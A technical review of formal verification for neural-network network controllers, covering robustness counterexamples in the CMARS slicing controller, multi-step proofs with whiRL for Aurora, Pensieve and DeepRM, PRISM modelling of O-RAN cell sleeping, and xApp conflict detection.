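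When one verifier finds a violation that another misses, the other has normally run out of time, so their results do not contradict each other. Combining their answers is therefore legitimate, and it leaves fewer undecided queries than any single verifier does. If one verifier reported a query as safe and another produced a counterexample, at least one would be wrong, and running the network on the counterexample would show which.

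The two versions with 30 levels complied best with the properties. With 15 levels, the three-layer version had many more violations than the two-layer one, especially of robustness. The extra layer also made the controller harder to analyse.

The most striking counterexample nevertheless comes from one of the better versions, with two layers and 30 levels. The cell has few active devices, little traffic and no recent SLA violations, and the agent allocates 3 units. When the inputs change by 0.001, a tenth of the permitted amount, it allocates 29. Because the agents decide in turn, this could leave almost nothing for later slices. Those slices might not need much in a quiet cell, but an urgent message on the low-delay slice cannot wait for the next decision.

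In another counterexample, from the two-layer version with 15 levels, the slice's allocation changes in the more dangerous direction. A small change in the inputs reduces the allocation from 9 units to 1, even though the queues are about half full, many devices are active and the slice has recently missed its targets. The printed formula would have allowed this difference of exactly 8, which suggests that its tolerance is too loose.

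### Why a small change can cause a large jump

Such jumps can arise because the network's output layer scores each level separately, and nothing in its structure makes adjacent levels, such as 3 and 4, score similarly. The allocation changes wherever two levels tie for the highest score, so if levels 3 and 29 tie at some input, an arbitrarily small step across that point moves the allocation by 26 units. A smaller ε shrinks the set of inputs from which the jump is possible but does not eliminate the violation, so the size of the jump is more informative than the figure of 0.001.

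Every controller that reacts to its inputs must change level somewhere, so if a difference of one level counted as a robustness violation, only a controller that always chooses the same level could pass. A realistic requirement is that neighbouring inputs lead to neighbouring levels. Zangooei and colleagues point out that limiting how fast the scores change would not guarantee this, because a slight change in the scores can still alter which one is highest.

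Scores that change sharply with small changes in the input can add to the problem. In the counterexample where the allocation falls from 9 to 1, no input moves by more than 0.01, but the score for level 9 drops from 0.705 to −0.018.

Some counterexamples may describe states that cannot occur. One input is based on a number of devices, and if its scale runs from 0 to 100 devices, a change of 0.001 corresponds to a tenth of a device. The input ranges also permit combinations that a real cell would never produce, such as heavy traffic from no users. A proof that also covers impossible inputs still holds for the real ones. For a counterexample, however, an engineer must judge whether the state is possible. If it is not, the engineer can add a condition that excludes it and run the query again.

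### How the search grows

In 2023, Zangooei and colleagues tested a CMARS network with a single layer of 32 units and 30 levels, allowing no tolerance in the monotonicity checks. Channel compensation was the only property that held. In the robustness check, Gurobi found an input change of 0.0001 that moved the allocation by 16 units. Queries on networks with two layers of 32 units took 0.87 seconds on average, but wider layers raised this to hours.

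The comparison of sizes is cleaner for Pensieve, which Zangooei, Weil and colleagues trained with layers of 128 units (about 103,000 weights and constants) and of 64 units (about 27,000). Marabou could not verify either version because it does not support the way Pensieve's first layer separates its inputs. The two versions earned almost the same reward in training, but the smaller one produced about 45% fewer unknown results. For the larger version, about 60% of the settled queries were settled by only one verifier, compared with 35% for the smaller. An operator who expects to verify a controller therefore has a good reason to try a smaller network first.

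The range of inputs matters as much as the size of the network. In the Pensieve tests, the verifiers settled most queries when each input covered 60% or 80% of its range, but the share of unknown results grew as coverage approached 100%. That share also varied between stages of training, even with the same architecture and input ranges, so the difficulty depends partly on the function the network has learned.

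A proof over a reduced input range can miss violations outside it, as happened with Aurora, a learned congestion controller with nine inputs. Marabou, Alpha-Beta-CROWN and Gurobi each proved all three of Aurora's properties over 70% of each input's range. Over the full range, Gurobi found a violation of every property, and the other two verifiers ran out of time. With nine inputs, the reduced range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the input space's volume. It also excludes the ends of each input's scale, which in a cell include full buffers and very poor channels, the conditions an operator most wants a proof to cover.

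Zangooei and colleagues call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the statistical coverage of a forecast. It measures how much of the range the verifier examined, not how often real inputs fall in the examined part.

Verifiers also restrict the choice of network. The original Aurora uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that many verifiers cannot handle, instead of ReLU. The study uses a version retrained with ReLU units, which has comparable performance. The proofs and counterexamples apply to that version, not to the original.

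### Where properties come from

All of these properties came from people who know how networks should behave. An engineer does not need to understand the neural network to state that a slice with a worse channel should not lose blocks. Engineers can easily think of rules for extreme conditions and for the effect of one input at a time, but cases in between may have no obvious right answer. For future work, Zangooei and colleagues suggest measuring how the action responds to each input on recorded data and proposing a monotonicity property wherever the response always has the same sign. This would find rules that the controller already seems to follow, so an engineer would still have to decide whether they are desirable.

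Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, derive requirements from the algorithms that a neural network is meant to replace. Their tool, SpecTRA, needs only recordings of what these reference algorithms did, not their code. It divides the input space into small boxes and keeps those with enough recordings from every reference algorithm. It then discards boxes in which the algorithms collectively chose every possible action, since these provide no guidance. Finally, it groups nearby boxes with similar actions and turns each group into a rule that the network must choose one of those actions for inputs in that range.

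SpecTRA produced 30 rules for Pensieve using two established streaming algorithms, one based on the buffer level and one that plans ahead with a model (MPC). One rule permits only the two lowest bitrates when the buffer is nearly empty (4 to 5 seconds of video) and recent downloads have been slow. A hand-written rule would probably have covered only the most extreme cases, in which the lowest bitrate is the only sensible choice.

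Chaudhary and colleagues then ran Alpha-Beta-CROWN on three versions of Pensieve, allowing ten minutes per rule. For each version, it proved between one and five of the 30 rules, found counterexamples to between 20 and 28, and ran out of time on the rest. Yet on recorded data, the same networks obeyed the rules in 96% to 99% of the cases where they applied.

These counterexamples are weaker evidence of a fault than a jump from 3 units to 29. MPC is one of the algorithms behind the rules, but its choices matched them in only 87% of the recorded cases that the rules covered, a lower rate than the neural networks achieved. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the rules as guidance rather than strict requirements, since a network that always copied the old algorithms could never improve on them. A counterexample is therefore useful only with a further argument that the decision is bad. In one counterexample,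 Pensieve picks the highest bitrate when the buffer holds a single segment of video and the last download was slow, a choice that is likely to interrupt playback.

An automatically derived rule can also be a poor one. For Aurora, SpecTRA produced a single rule, which requires the controller to raise or lower its sending rate, rather than leave it unchanged, over a broad range of conditions. Aurora's output varies continuously, so if it is positive in one part of that range and negative in another, it must be zero somewhere in between. Taken literally, the rule therefore forbids the controller from raising its rate in one part of the range and lowering it in another. Alpha-Beta-CROWN timed out when checking the rule for all three versions of Aurora.

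To apply the idea to slicing, an operator would need recordings from a trusted allocation rule. An operator that already divides capacity by fixed rules could collect them, but Chaudhary and colleagues tested SpecTRA only on video streaming and congestion control.

As Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge, a controller can also satisfy monotonicity and robustness while ignoring its measurements. One that always gives a slice ten blocks satisfies both because its allocation never changes. It even meets the requirement that the low-delay slice get at least ten blocks when its buffer is nearly full, although adding a rule that an idle slice gets at most five would exclude it. More generally, these properties are worth proving only for a controller that already performs well in simulation or tests, and the proof has to be reported with performance figures.

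### How much of this concerns real xApps

Very little published work directly verifies the neural network inside an xApp. In their August 2026 survey, Lu and colleagues conclude that this remains less developed than verifying simplified models of an xApp's behaviour. They name scale as a recurring obstacle, since exact methods need much more computation with many measurements, continuous actions and large networks. Soundrarajan and colleagues add that suitable methods would have to work across suppliers and on the timescales of RAN control. Speed matters less for a proof completed before deployment than for one an operator must repeat whenever the model changes.

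CMARS is an important but narrow example. It is representative of controllers that take in a few dozen summary measurements, have a few thousand weights and choose from a short list of allocations. Exact verification of such controllers is feasible on a single server and finds faults that do not show up in average performance. CMARS is not representative of controllers that read raw radio signals or set many quantities at once. The forecasting Transformers described earlier are also well outside the range of networks tested.

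CMARS is not a deployed product either. Zangooei and colleagues modelled one cell and one direction of transmission and evaluated the controller only in simulation, leaving an Open RAN testbed for later. The counterexamples are specific to those trained networks, and another training run could remove them or produce different ones. No one has shown how often a live cell would come close to the inputs in those counterexamples.

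Each of the three properties also covers only one agent, so none of them ensures that the slices' combined allocations stay within the cell's supply of blocks. A verifier could check that no agent ever takes more than the number of available blocks, since that number is one of each agent's inputs. If this holds and the software subtracts each allocation before the next agent decides, the total stays within the supply.

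## Proving properties of a sequence of decisions

A low-delay slice may lose no data if it gets too few resource blocks for one interval, but twenty such intervals in a row can fill its buffer. Each allocation also affects the controller's next measurements, so a verifier has to analyze a sequence of decisions to determine whether a shortage can last.

Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL to prove properties of a sequence of decisions and applied it to learning-augmented systems, their term for computer and network systems that contain a trained policy. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) had already tried the same formulation on the shortest possible runs. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) then added proofs for runs of unlimited length in a second version, whiRL 2.0.

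### Bounded model checking

In whiRL, a state is a complete set of inputs to the neural network. I marks the initial states, B marks the bad ones, and the transition relation T(x, x′) holds if x′ can follow x after one decision. Bounded model checking looks for a run of k states that starts correctly and includes a bad state:

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ)).

whiRL turns this into an ordinary verification query by placing k copies of the neural network side by side, one per decision, and passing the result to Marabou. diffRL also joins copies, but Zangooei and colleagues use them to compare two inputs to a single decision. In whiRL, each copy's output restricts the next copy's input.

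Copying the network can greatly increase the computation needed for verification. For a network with n ReLU units, t copies raise the maximum number of on-off patterns from 2ⁿ to 2^(tn). The congestion controller Aurora has 48 units, so the maximum is about 280 trillion patterns for one decision and a 116-digit number for eight.

Overlap between successive inputs removes some of this burden. Aurora receives three measurements for each of its last ten decisions, or 30 numbers. The next input drops the oldest three, shifts the rest and adds three new ones. Ten successive inputs therefore contain 57 separate numbers instead of 300. Eliyahu and colleagues call these shifting records history buffers and write the overlap into T, so that the verifier doesn't search histories that contradict each other.

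Some properties can be proved with a single copy of the network. Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate their method by using three copies of the toy network described earlier to check whether its output always stays below 10. That output never exceeds 4 for any input, so a query on one copy is enough to prove the property for runs of every length. Several copies are necessary when a property holds only because certain inputs cannot follow one another.

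A counterexample from bounded model checking is a complete run that an engineer can replay. An UNSAT result rules out violations only in runs of up to k states. For a slicing controller that decides every 250 milliseconds, eight decisions span two seconds of operation.

Liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, need a different search. No finite run can violate them, because the good event might still come later. whiRL therefore looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one, since that loop could repeat forever. This search cannot detect an endless run that never repeats a state, and no state ever repeats if the input includes a counter, such as the number of video segments left. In that case, Eliyahu and colleagues use *bounded liveness*, which requires a good state within a set number of steps. Bounded liveness would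 suit an SLA that requires, for example, a slice to return to its delay target within eight decisions.

### Congestion control and video streaming

In the tests of Aurora, "excellent" conditions mean that all packets arrive and latency stays within 1% of its minimum. "Heavy loss" means that latency is equally low but at most half of the packets arrive, as can happen on a link with very small buffers.

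| Controller | Conditions throughout the run | Requirement | Steps | Result from whiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent | Eventually change the rate | Up to 10 | No violation found |
| Aurora | Excellent | Eventually raise the rate | 2 | Violated: the rate falls to its minimum and stays there |
| Aurora | Heavy loss | Lower the rate at once | 1 | Violated: the rate stays the same |
| Aurora | Heavy loss | Eventually lower the rate | Up to 8 | No violation found |
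| Pensieve | Fast downloads | Not stream the whole video at the lowest quality | 2 to 8 | Violated at every length |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads, nearly empty buffer | Eventually choose the lowest quality | 2 to 8 | No violation found |

Checking the requirement that Aurora eventually lower its rate took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. At nine steps, the tool reached its 24-hour limit.

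Pensieve's counterexamples are videos of 12 to 36 seconds in which every segment after the first arrives at the lowest quality, even though the connection could have carried a better one. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward causes this, because it penalizes interrupted playback much more than poor quality. A slicing reward that penalizes missed targets much more than idle blocks might well produce a similar bias. Longer training did not help Aurora. Two of its four properties already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the other two never held.

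These results are for altered versions of the controllers. Aurora again used ReLU units. Pensieve's original network picks a quality at random according to the probabilities it computes, but whiRL can handle only policies that always make the same choice for the same input.

### DeepRM and the baseband pool

DeepRM allocates a computing cluster's resources to jobs, which makes it the closest of the three systems to a scheduler for a baseband pool. At each time step, its neural network receives current processor and memory use, the requirements of up to five queued jobs, and the number of jobs waiting behind them. It either starts one of the queued jobs or waits. The test cluster has ten units of processor capacity and ten of memory. A small job uses one unit of each for one step, while a large job uses the entire cluster for 20 steps.

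| Cluster and queue | Expected action | Kazak and colleagues | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half free, five small jobs | Start a job | Fails | Unclear | Holds |
| Empty, one large job | Start it | Holds | Unclear | Not covered |
| Full, five small jobs | Wait | Fails | Fails | Always fails |
| Full, five large jobs | Wait | Fails | Fails | Always fails |

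The two unclear entries come from an inconsistency in the whiRL paper. It reports a proof of "property 1", the requirement about five small jobs, but describes the result as one about one large job in an empty cluster. The 2019 results support the description, while those of Amir and colleagues fit the property number. All three papers also report the more worrying result that DeepRM can try to start a job when the cluster is full.

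Amir and colleagues used *abstraction* to find out why. They let the inputs for processor and memory use take any value between 0 and 1, so that a proof would hold however busy the cluster was. Within seconds, the verifier proved that whenever the queue contains five identical jobs of either size, DeepRM prefers starting job 2 to waiting. With such a queue, the network never waits, even when the cluster has no room, so the earlier counterexamples were not isolated cases.

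The harm this does depends on the software around the network. If that software ignores a request that doesn't fit, the wrong choice may do no harm. If it starts the job anyway, two jobs compete for the same processors, which in a baseband pool could make both miss their deadlines.

DeepRM's input format caused another problem. The network receives the state of the cluster as a kind of image, in which many different values can represent the same level of use. Kazak and colleagues found that some of these values led to bad decisions even when the cluster's actual state stayed the same. A designer can avoid this by giving each level of use only one representation.

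All of the DeepRM results concern a single decision, and Amir and colleagues did not apply their multi-step proof method to DeepRM. A natural requirement for a sequence of decisions is that every job start within a set number of steps. Kazak and colleagues mention this requirement and note that the state would also have to record the time since a job was last scheduled. It would be the central requirement for a baseband pool, because decoding that starts too late is useless.

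Size alone would not rule out such a study. Eliyahu and colleagues list a controller for saving power in cloud RANs among the systems whose networks are small enough to consider verifying. Its network has 96 units, twice as many as Aurora's, so four copies have as many units as the eight copies of Aurora that took hours. But they did not verify the controller, and the number of units is only a rough guide to difficulty.

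### Proofs for runs of any length

Suppose that after each decision a slice is either *served* or *short* of capacity. A served slice can stay served or become short, but the controller always corrects a shortage at the next decision, so a short slice can only become served. The property to check is that every run keeps returning to *served*.

Bounded model checking could examine runs of 10 or 100 states without ever covering them all. *k-induction* instead checks whether k short states can occur in a row, starting from any state. For k = 1 this is possible, since the slice can be short once. For k = 2 the query is UNSAT, because the slice cannot go from short to short. A run that stopped returning to *served* would contain two short states in a row, so two copies are enough to rule out such runs of any length.

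The method can fail to reach an answer. For example, suppose the model also has a third state, *stalled*, that leads only to itself and that no real run can enter. The query then finds a sequence of stalled states for every k, although the requirement still holds for all real runs. Adding an *invariant*, a condition that holds in every initial state and that every transition preserves, solves this problem. Here the invariant is "the slice is not stalled", and with it the proof works again at k = 2.

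To prove that a system never reaches a bad state, k-induction checks that no sequence of k acceptable states can be followed by a bad one. Bounded model checking must separately show that no run reaches a bad state within its first k states. The earlier argument that a buffer never overflows uses k-induction with k = 1. whiRL 2.0 alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, raising k until it finds a violation, completes a proof or runs out of time.

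With k = 5, Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss. The proof also limits the delay, because it shows that Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions made under these conditions. The query took about four and a half hours.

Amir and colleagues also report a proof, with k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions, but whiRL had found a counterexample to this property at the same k. The two results cannot both be right for the same network and conditions, because the counterexample contains two consecutive states without an increase, which the proof rules out. A different training run could explain the discrepancy, but Amir and colleagues do not mention the counterexample and describe the property as one that the older tool could not settle. Both groups published their code, so other researchers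 could check the results.

The proof for Pensieve is narrower than its summary suggests. Amir and colleagues state that Pensieve lowers the video quality when downloads are slow, and they report a proof with k = 1 that took about 20 minutes. The formal version in their appendix fixes the buffer at four seconds and gives all eight past downloads the same duration, between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. It shows only that Pensieve doesn't pick the highest quality under these conditions.

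Finding a useful invariant is difficult, and no algorithm can do it for every system, so whiRL 2.0 has the user guide the search. For example, Aurora sometimes lowers its sending rate in excellent conditions. The user asks how much a single decision can lower the rate, and the tool bounds the answer by binary search over the possible outputs. A proof about a sequence of decisions can then build on that bound.

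A similar search found that several versions of Aurora that had earned about the same reward in training behaved differently in unfamiliar conditions. In some versions, failures to slow down depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest loss measurements in the history, while in others they depended on the absolute values.

### The missing model of the cell

The Aurora proofs need almost no model of the internet. T mainly requires the history to shift by one place, and the network may respond in any way that fits the stated conditions. This is enough for a claim such as "if heavy loss continues, the rate falls". An operator who wants to know that a buffer never overflows also needs a model of how each allocation changes the queue. A simple version is

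q′ = max(0, q + a − b·c),

where q is the data waiting, a the new arrivals, b the number of blocks granted and c the amount of data one block carries.

Marabou and similar verifiers accept only linear conditions and combinations of them, but b·c is a product of two variables. A controller with 15 allocation levels avoids this problem because b is constant at each level, so the model splits into 15 linear cases. The model also needs limits on how quickly arrivals and channel quality can change. If the controller uses the recent rate of SLA violations as an input, as CMARS does, the state must record which recent intervals had violations. Because measurements reach a RIC late, the state must also include both the true queue and the older value that the controller receives. With one CMARS agent per slice, eight decisions for three slices would require 24 copies of a neural network.

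The limits on the channel matter most. Suppose the buffer holds 100 units, at most 20 units arrive per interval, and a verifier has proved that the controller grants ten blocks whenever more than 60 units are waiting.

If the model lets a block carry anything from 0 to 4 units, the verifier finds an overflow in which the blocks carry nothing for three intervals and the queue grows from 60 to 80, 100 and 120. If the channel in that cell never fails for that long, this counterexample is *spurious*, because it contains transitions that cannot happen.

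If the model assumes that every block carries at least 2 units, ten blocks can carry as much as can arrive in an interval. By the earlier overflow argument, a queue that starts at 80 units (60 + 20) or less then never exceeds 80. But if a deep fade cuts the capacity to 1 unit per block, the real queue can grow by 10 units per interval and go from 80 to 110 in three intervals. The proof is still correct for the model, but it no longer bounds the queue in the real cell.

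A model can support a proof about the real system only if it includes everything the system can do, although counterexamples from an incomplete model may still be genuine. Allowing extra behavior can cause false alarms but does not invalidate proofs, so Eliyahu and colleagues recommend making T too permissive when they cannot describe it exactly. For a radio channel, the safest assumption is that a block may carry nothing for any length of time, but then no controller can prevent an overflow. Proving that a controller prevents overflow therefore requires assuming a higher minimum, and past measurements cannot prove that the channel will stay above it. A Markov-chain model of fading avoids a hard limit but no longer provides the guarantee.

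*SafeSlice* (2025) reports that slicing policies trained by reinforcement learning do well in simulation but run into difficulties in physical O-RAN systems because the two differ. It trains a separate model to estimate the cost of each allocation and replaces unsafe allocations with the nearest safe ones. An engineer could also train a model of the cell and include it in the proof, since *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) allows the environment to be a neural network too.

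The proof would then apply to the learned model of the cell. To extend it to the real cell, the engineer would have to add a margin for the model's error at every step. If conformal prediction supplies a margin that holds 99% of the time, the guarantee for ten consecutive steps is only 90%, and even that requires calibration data that resemble the states the controller will produce.

### Multi-step verification since 2021

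Networking researchers disagree about whether such proofs are practical. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) argues that they are not. Verifying the throughput of Sage, a recent congestion controller, would require modeling its neural network together with the Linux kernel's timing, the queues and the changing link over hundreds of round trips.

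Another approach is to search for bad sequences of network conditions by running the controller in the environment in which it was trained. The controller's performance on each sequence is compared with that of the best of several established algorithms, so that an outage no algorithm could handle doesn't count against it. Pensieve, Sage and a load balancer called Park lost between 43% and 64% of the achievable performance in the worst sequences found. On one fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than that of the standard algorithm BBR. This approach needs no separate model, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst possible loss.

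Researchers in aerospace have had more success with k-induction because they have equations for the motion of a spacecraft. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, verified a neural network that steers one spacecraft towards another. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 71 regions and proved for each that, within k steps, the craft either gets closer or slows down. The median k was 3 and the largest was 12. Half of the proofs took less than two seconds, and the slowest took 72 minutes.

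The original network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, failed in many regions at every k they tried, so they retrained a version with 20 units per layer. They proved that the craft eventually starts moving towards its target, but not that it arrives.

Several newer tools are designed for larger networks and more complicated environments. One difficulty is that small approximation errors grow from step to step. Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 1 and the controller subtracts exactly x, so the next state is always 0. A tool that bounds the state and the action separately, each between 0 and 1, computes a range of −1 to 1 for the next state. After another step, the range is −2 to 2.

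Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, avoid much of this growth by combining the controller and its environment over all steps in a single graph, which preserves the links between states and actions. They enclose each non-linear part of the environment between linear bounds and use graphics processors to split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but call scalability the central obstacle. If each step of the environment is a linear formula plus a constant, *BernBRS* (2026) can merge several steps and the controller into one neural network without approximation. If that formula simplifies the real system, the guarantee covers only the simplified version.

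No one seems to have published a multi-step proof about a neural controller in a RAN yet. Lu and colleagues suggest that verification can run offline before deployment, so a query that takes several hours would not be an obstacle in itself. The lack of a trustworthy model of the cell is harder to overcome.

Splitting the proof into two steps may work better than unrolling a longer run. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug dosing, describes a method by Teuber and colleagues in which an engineer first proves that any controller obeying a certain rule keeps the system safe forever, and a verifier then checks that the neural network obeys this rule in every decision. In the buffer example, the rule is to grant ten blocks whenever more than 60 units are waiting. Checking it requires one copy of the network, and the argument that the queue never exceeds 80 units covers runs of any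 length, provided that arrivals stay at or below 20 units and every block carries at least 2.

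## Model checking a control policy together with its cells and users

The whiRL proofs include an entire neural network but almost nothing about the cell it controls. In probabilistic model checking, the engineer usually describes the cells, the users and the control policy in detail, but represents a learned predictor only by the numbers it outputs, such as the rate at which a user comes online. A program then computes probabilities and long-run averages over every behavior the description allows.

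### A user who switches on and off

The description is often a continuous-time Markov chain, a set of states with a rate λ for each possible transition. If only one transition is possible from a state, it happens within t time units with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and takes 1/λ time units on average. The chain is memoryless, so a user who has been on for an hour is as likely to switch off in the next minute as one who has just arrived.

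Suppose a user leaves "off" at rate 0.1 and "on" at rate 0.01. Off periods then last 10 time units on average and on periods 100. In the long run the user switches on as often as off, so the share of time p spent on satisfies

0.01p = 0.1(1 − p), which gives p = 0.1/0.11 ≈ 91%.

The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) names PRISM and Storm among the mature tools for such models. PRISM accepts several kinds of query, including these:

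| Query | Meaning | Answer for this user |
|---|---|---|
| `S=? [on]` | Long-run share of time spent on | 91% |
| `P=? [F<=10 on]` | Probability that a user who is off switches on within 10 units | 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63% |
| `R=? [S]` | Long-run average of a "reward", a number attached to each state | 0.91, if "on" costs 1 unit of power and "off" costs 0.01 |

### Three cells and nine users

*Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in O-RAN via Formal Verification* (Metere, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses PRISM to study a policy that puts idle cells to sleep. The modelled network has three cells and nine users at fixed locations. A user who switches on joins an operating cell that is in range and has a free place, chosen at random if there are several. If there is none, the user wakes a sleeping cell in range or, if that is impossible, gets no service. A user who switches off gives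 up their place.

As written, the policy lets a cell sleep when every user in its range is off. The published PRISM code lets a cell sleep as soon as it serves nobody, which saves more energy because a neighbouring cell may be serving the users who are still on.

In the base case, each cell has five places and uses 1 unit of power when operating and 0.01 when sleeping, and every user has the rates from the example above. Anyone reusing the model should check the labels, because the rate of leaving "on" is labelled *r_on* in the paper's table but `ue1_off_rate` in the code.

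PRISM calculated that 2.265 cells operate on average. Including the power used by sleeping cells, the network uses 2.273 units, 24% less than three cells that never sleep. A policy could save little more without cutting service. Users 4 and 7 can reach only cell 3, and at least one of them is on 99% of the time. User 8 can reach only cell 2 and is on 91% of the time. Any policy that always serves these three users therefore needs at least 1.90 cells on average. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to wake a cell, although Metere and colleagues list frequent switching as a problem.

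The availability query computes the probability that a user who is on but unconnected gets a place within t time units. It takes the minimum over all states in which the user is waiting, so the result is for the worst starting state. For seven of the nine users, the probability reaches 0.97 within 4 units. For users 4 and 7, it is still about 0.5 after 20 units.

Both figures can be roughly reproduced by hand. A user connects to a cell with a free place at a rate of 1, so the probability of connecting within 4 time units is 1 − e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.98. The small chance that the user switches off first lowers this to 0.97. The modellers chose the rate of 1 largely for convenience, because PRISM multiplies the rates of steps that two parts of a model take together. The 0.97 therefore reflects that choice and is little evidence of how fast a real phone connects.

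The other figure comes from a shortage of places, since cell 3 covers six users but has room for only five. In the worst case for user 4, the other five hold all the places. Each leaves at rate 0.01, so the first departure occurs at rate 0.05 and happens within 20 time units with probability 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63. The published probability is lower because releasing and taking the place also take time, and user 4 may switch off while waiting. Some of the five could use another cell, but the model has no handover, so they stay in cell 3 until they switch off.

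Metere and colleagues then changed one setting at a time.

| Change from the base case | Share of time each user is on | Cells operating on average | Worst-case service for user 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 2.27 | About 0.5 after 20 units |
| Six places per cell | 91% | 2.01 | Good within 4 units |
| Four places per cell | 91% | 2.90 | Among the two worst |
| Off periods last 1 unit, not 10 | 99% | 2.11 | Among the two worst |
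| On and off rates swapped | 9% | 0.75 | Between the best and the worst |
| User 3 can reach only cell 1 | 91% | 2.98 | Good within 4 units |

A sixth place per cell improves both energy use and service, because cells 2 and 3 can then serve all users and cell 1 hardly ever wakes. However, the extra place adds no power use in the model, since an operating cell uses 1 unit of power however many users it serves.

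The case with short off periods is harder to interpret because users are on more of the time than in the base case, yet fewer cells operate. An operator who looked only at the energy figure would count this as an improvement, but user 4 gets poor service. This happens because, in the code, a user who switches off comes back at rate 1 and the cell also releases the user's place at rate 1, so half the time the user returns before the place is free.

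### Should the model come before the xApp?

Metere and colleagues argue that this kind of formal analysis should be the first step in developing an xApp. The 2025 proceedings version, *Towards Achieving Energy Efficiency and Service Availability in 6G O-RAN*, adds the idea of a small digital twin built from formal models, on which engineers would check properties before deployment.

This is sensible advice for designing a policy. The model reveals the shortage in cell 3 before any training, and it shows that a sixth place would also save energy. Counting users and places would have revealed only the shortage.

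The experiments do not test the paper's stronger claim that AI predictions improve cell switching and avoid outages caused by static rules. The authors acknowledge that the model contains no trained predictor, and they assume that an xApp can learn the probabilities. The switching policy never uses those probabilities. It reacts to users as they arrive and leave, and the rates only determine how often they do so. All six cases use the same policy, so the experiments do not compare switching with and without predictions.

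### When the predicted rates are wrong

If a predictor supplies the rates, its errors affect every answer, some far more than others. Suppose the predictor says users stay on for 100 units on average, but they actually stay on for 200. The share of time they are on rises only from 91% to 95%. But the five users in cell 3 leave at a combined rate of 0.025, so the chance that at least one of them leaves within 20 units falls from 63% to 39%.

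An error in the predicted period lengths can even leave the long-run share unchanged. If both the on and off periods are twice as long as predicted, each user is still on exactly 91% of the time, but the chance of a departure within 20 units is again 39%. Comparing predicted and measured activity levels would not reveal the error, so an engineer who needs the time-bounded answer has to check the period lengths too.

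The worst case may lie between the lowest and highest plausible rates, so repeating the calculation for only those two may miss it. In the table above, users who are on 9%, 91% and 99% of the time need 0.75, 2.27 and 2.11 cells. An operator who checked only 9% and 99% would underestimate the energy use at 91%.

Users in the model also switch on and off independently. Metere and colleagues give sensors that monitor particular events as an example of such users, but sensors monitoring the same event would tend to switch on together. With the swapped rates, each user is on one-eleventh of the time. Six independent users are all on about 1 time in 1.8 million (11⁶), while six that always switch on and off together are all on 1 time in 11. Even if a predictor got every individual rate right, the model would still leave out this correlation.

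### Sampling when the model is too large

Each user in the code can be on or off and connected to one of three cells or to none, which makes eight combinations. Nine users have up to 8⁹ combinations, or about 134 million, before counting the states of the cells. Many of these cannot occur, but each additional user can multiply the total by up to eight. This growth is called state explosion, and Metere and colleagues report that it occurs in their models as the numbers of users and cells increase. A model of this form would already be very large with dozens of users in a single cell.

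Statistical model checking avoids building all the states. It simulates the model many times and counts how often the property holds. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate lies within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This requires 18,445 runs for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of users in the model. Reducing the error to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many runs.

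These runs are better evidence than the same number of slots from a live cell, because the program can make them independent. The result is still a statistical guarantee, not a proof, and it applies only to the model. Sampling is also poorly suited to two of the queries in the cell-switching study. Metere and colleagues point out that a finite run cannot directly show a long-run average, and for long-term questions they suggest other techniques, such as bounded model checking. The minimum over all waiting states is also difficult, because each starting state needs its own set of runs.

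### Conflicts between xApps

The cell-switching study builds on an earlier proposal with two xApps, one that puts lightly used cells to sleep and one that moves users between cells. Metere and colleagues replaced them with a single policy, so the two functions cannot conflict in their model. In a real network, the two xApps might come from different suppliers, and one could move users into a cell just as the other switches it off.

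The O-RAN ALLIANCE distinguishes three types of conflict. In a *direct* conflict, two applications set the same parameter. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of a slicing xApp and a load-balancing xApp that both change the number of resource blocks per slice. In an *indirect* conflict, the applications set different parameters that affect each other or the same performance measurement, and the connection is observable. An *implicit* conflict is similar, except that nobody can observe the connection in advance. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) calls the official definitions unclear, especially on the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts.

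*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) describes a system that keeps a list of which parameters are known to affect which measurements. Its working definition of an implicit conflict is an observed effect that is missing from this list, so no check against the list can rule out implicit conflicts.

*Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) presents an early framework for detecting and resolving conflicts inside the near-real-time RIC. In simulation, the framework significantly improved network performance but slightly reduced reliability.

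Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) try to predict conflicts between applications before deployment in *PACIFISTA*. They run each application in a test environment and record how often it chooses each parameter value and how the network performs as a result. A graph links applications to the parameters they set, and parameters to the measurements they affect. If two applications lead to the same node, they may conflict. They measure severity as the distance between the two applications' recorded distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator sets a tolerance, and PACIFISTA admits applications in order of priority as long as their conflicts stay within it.

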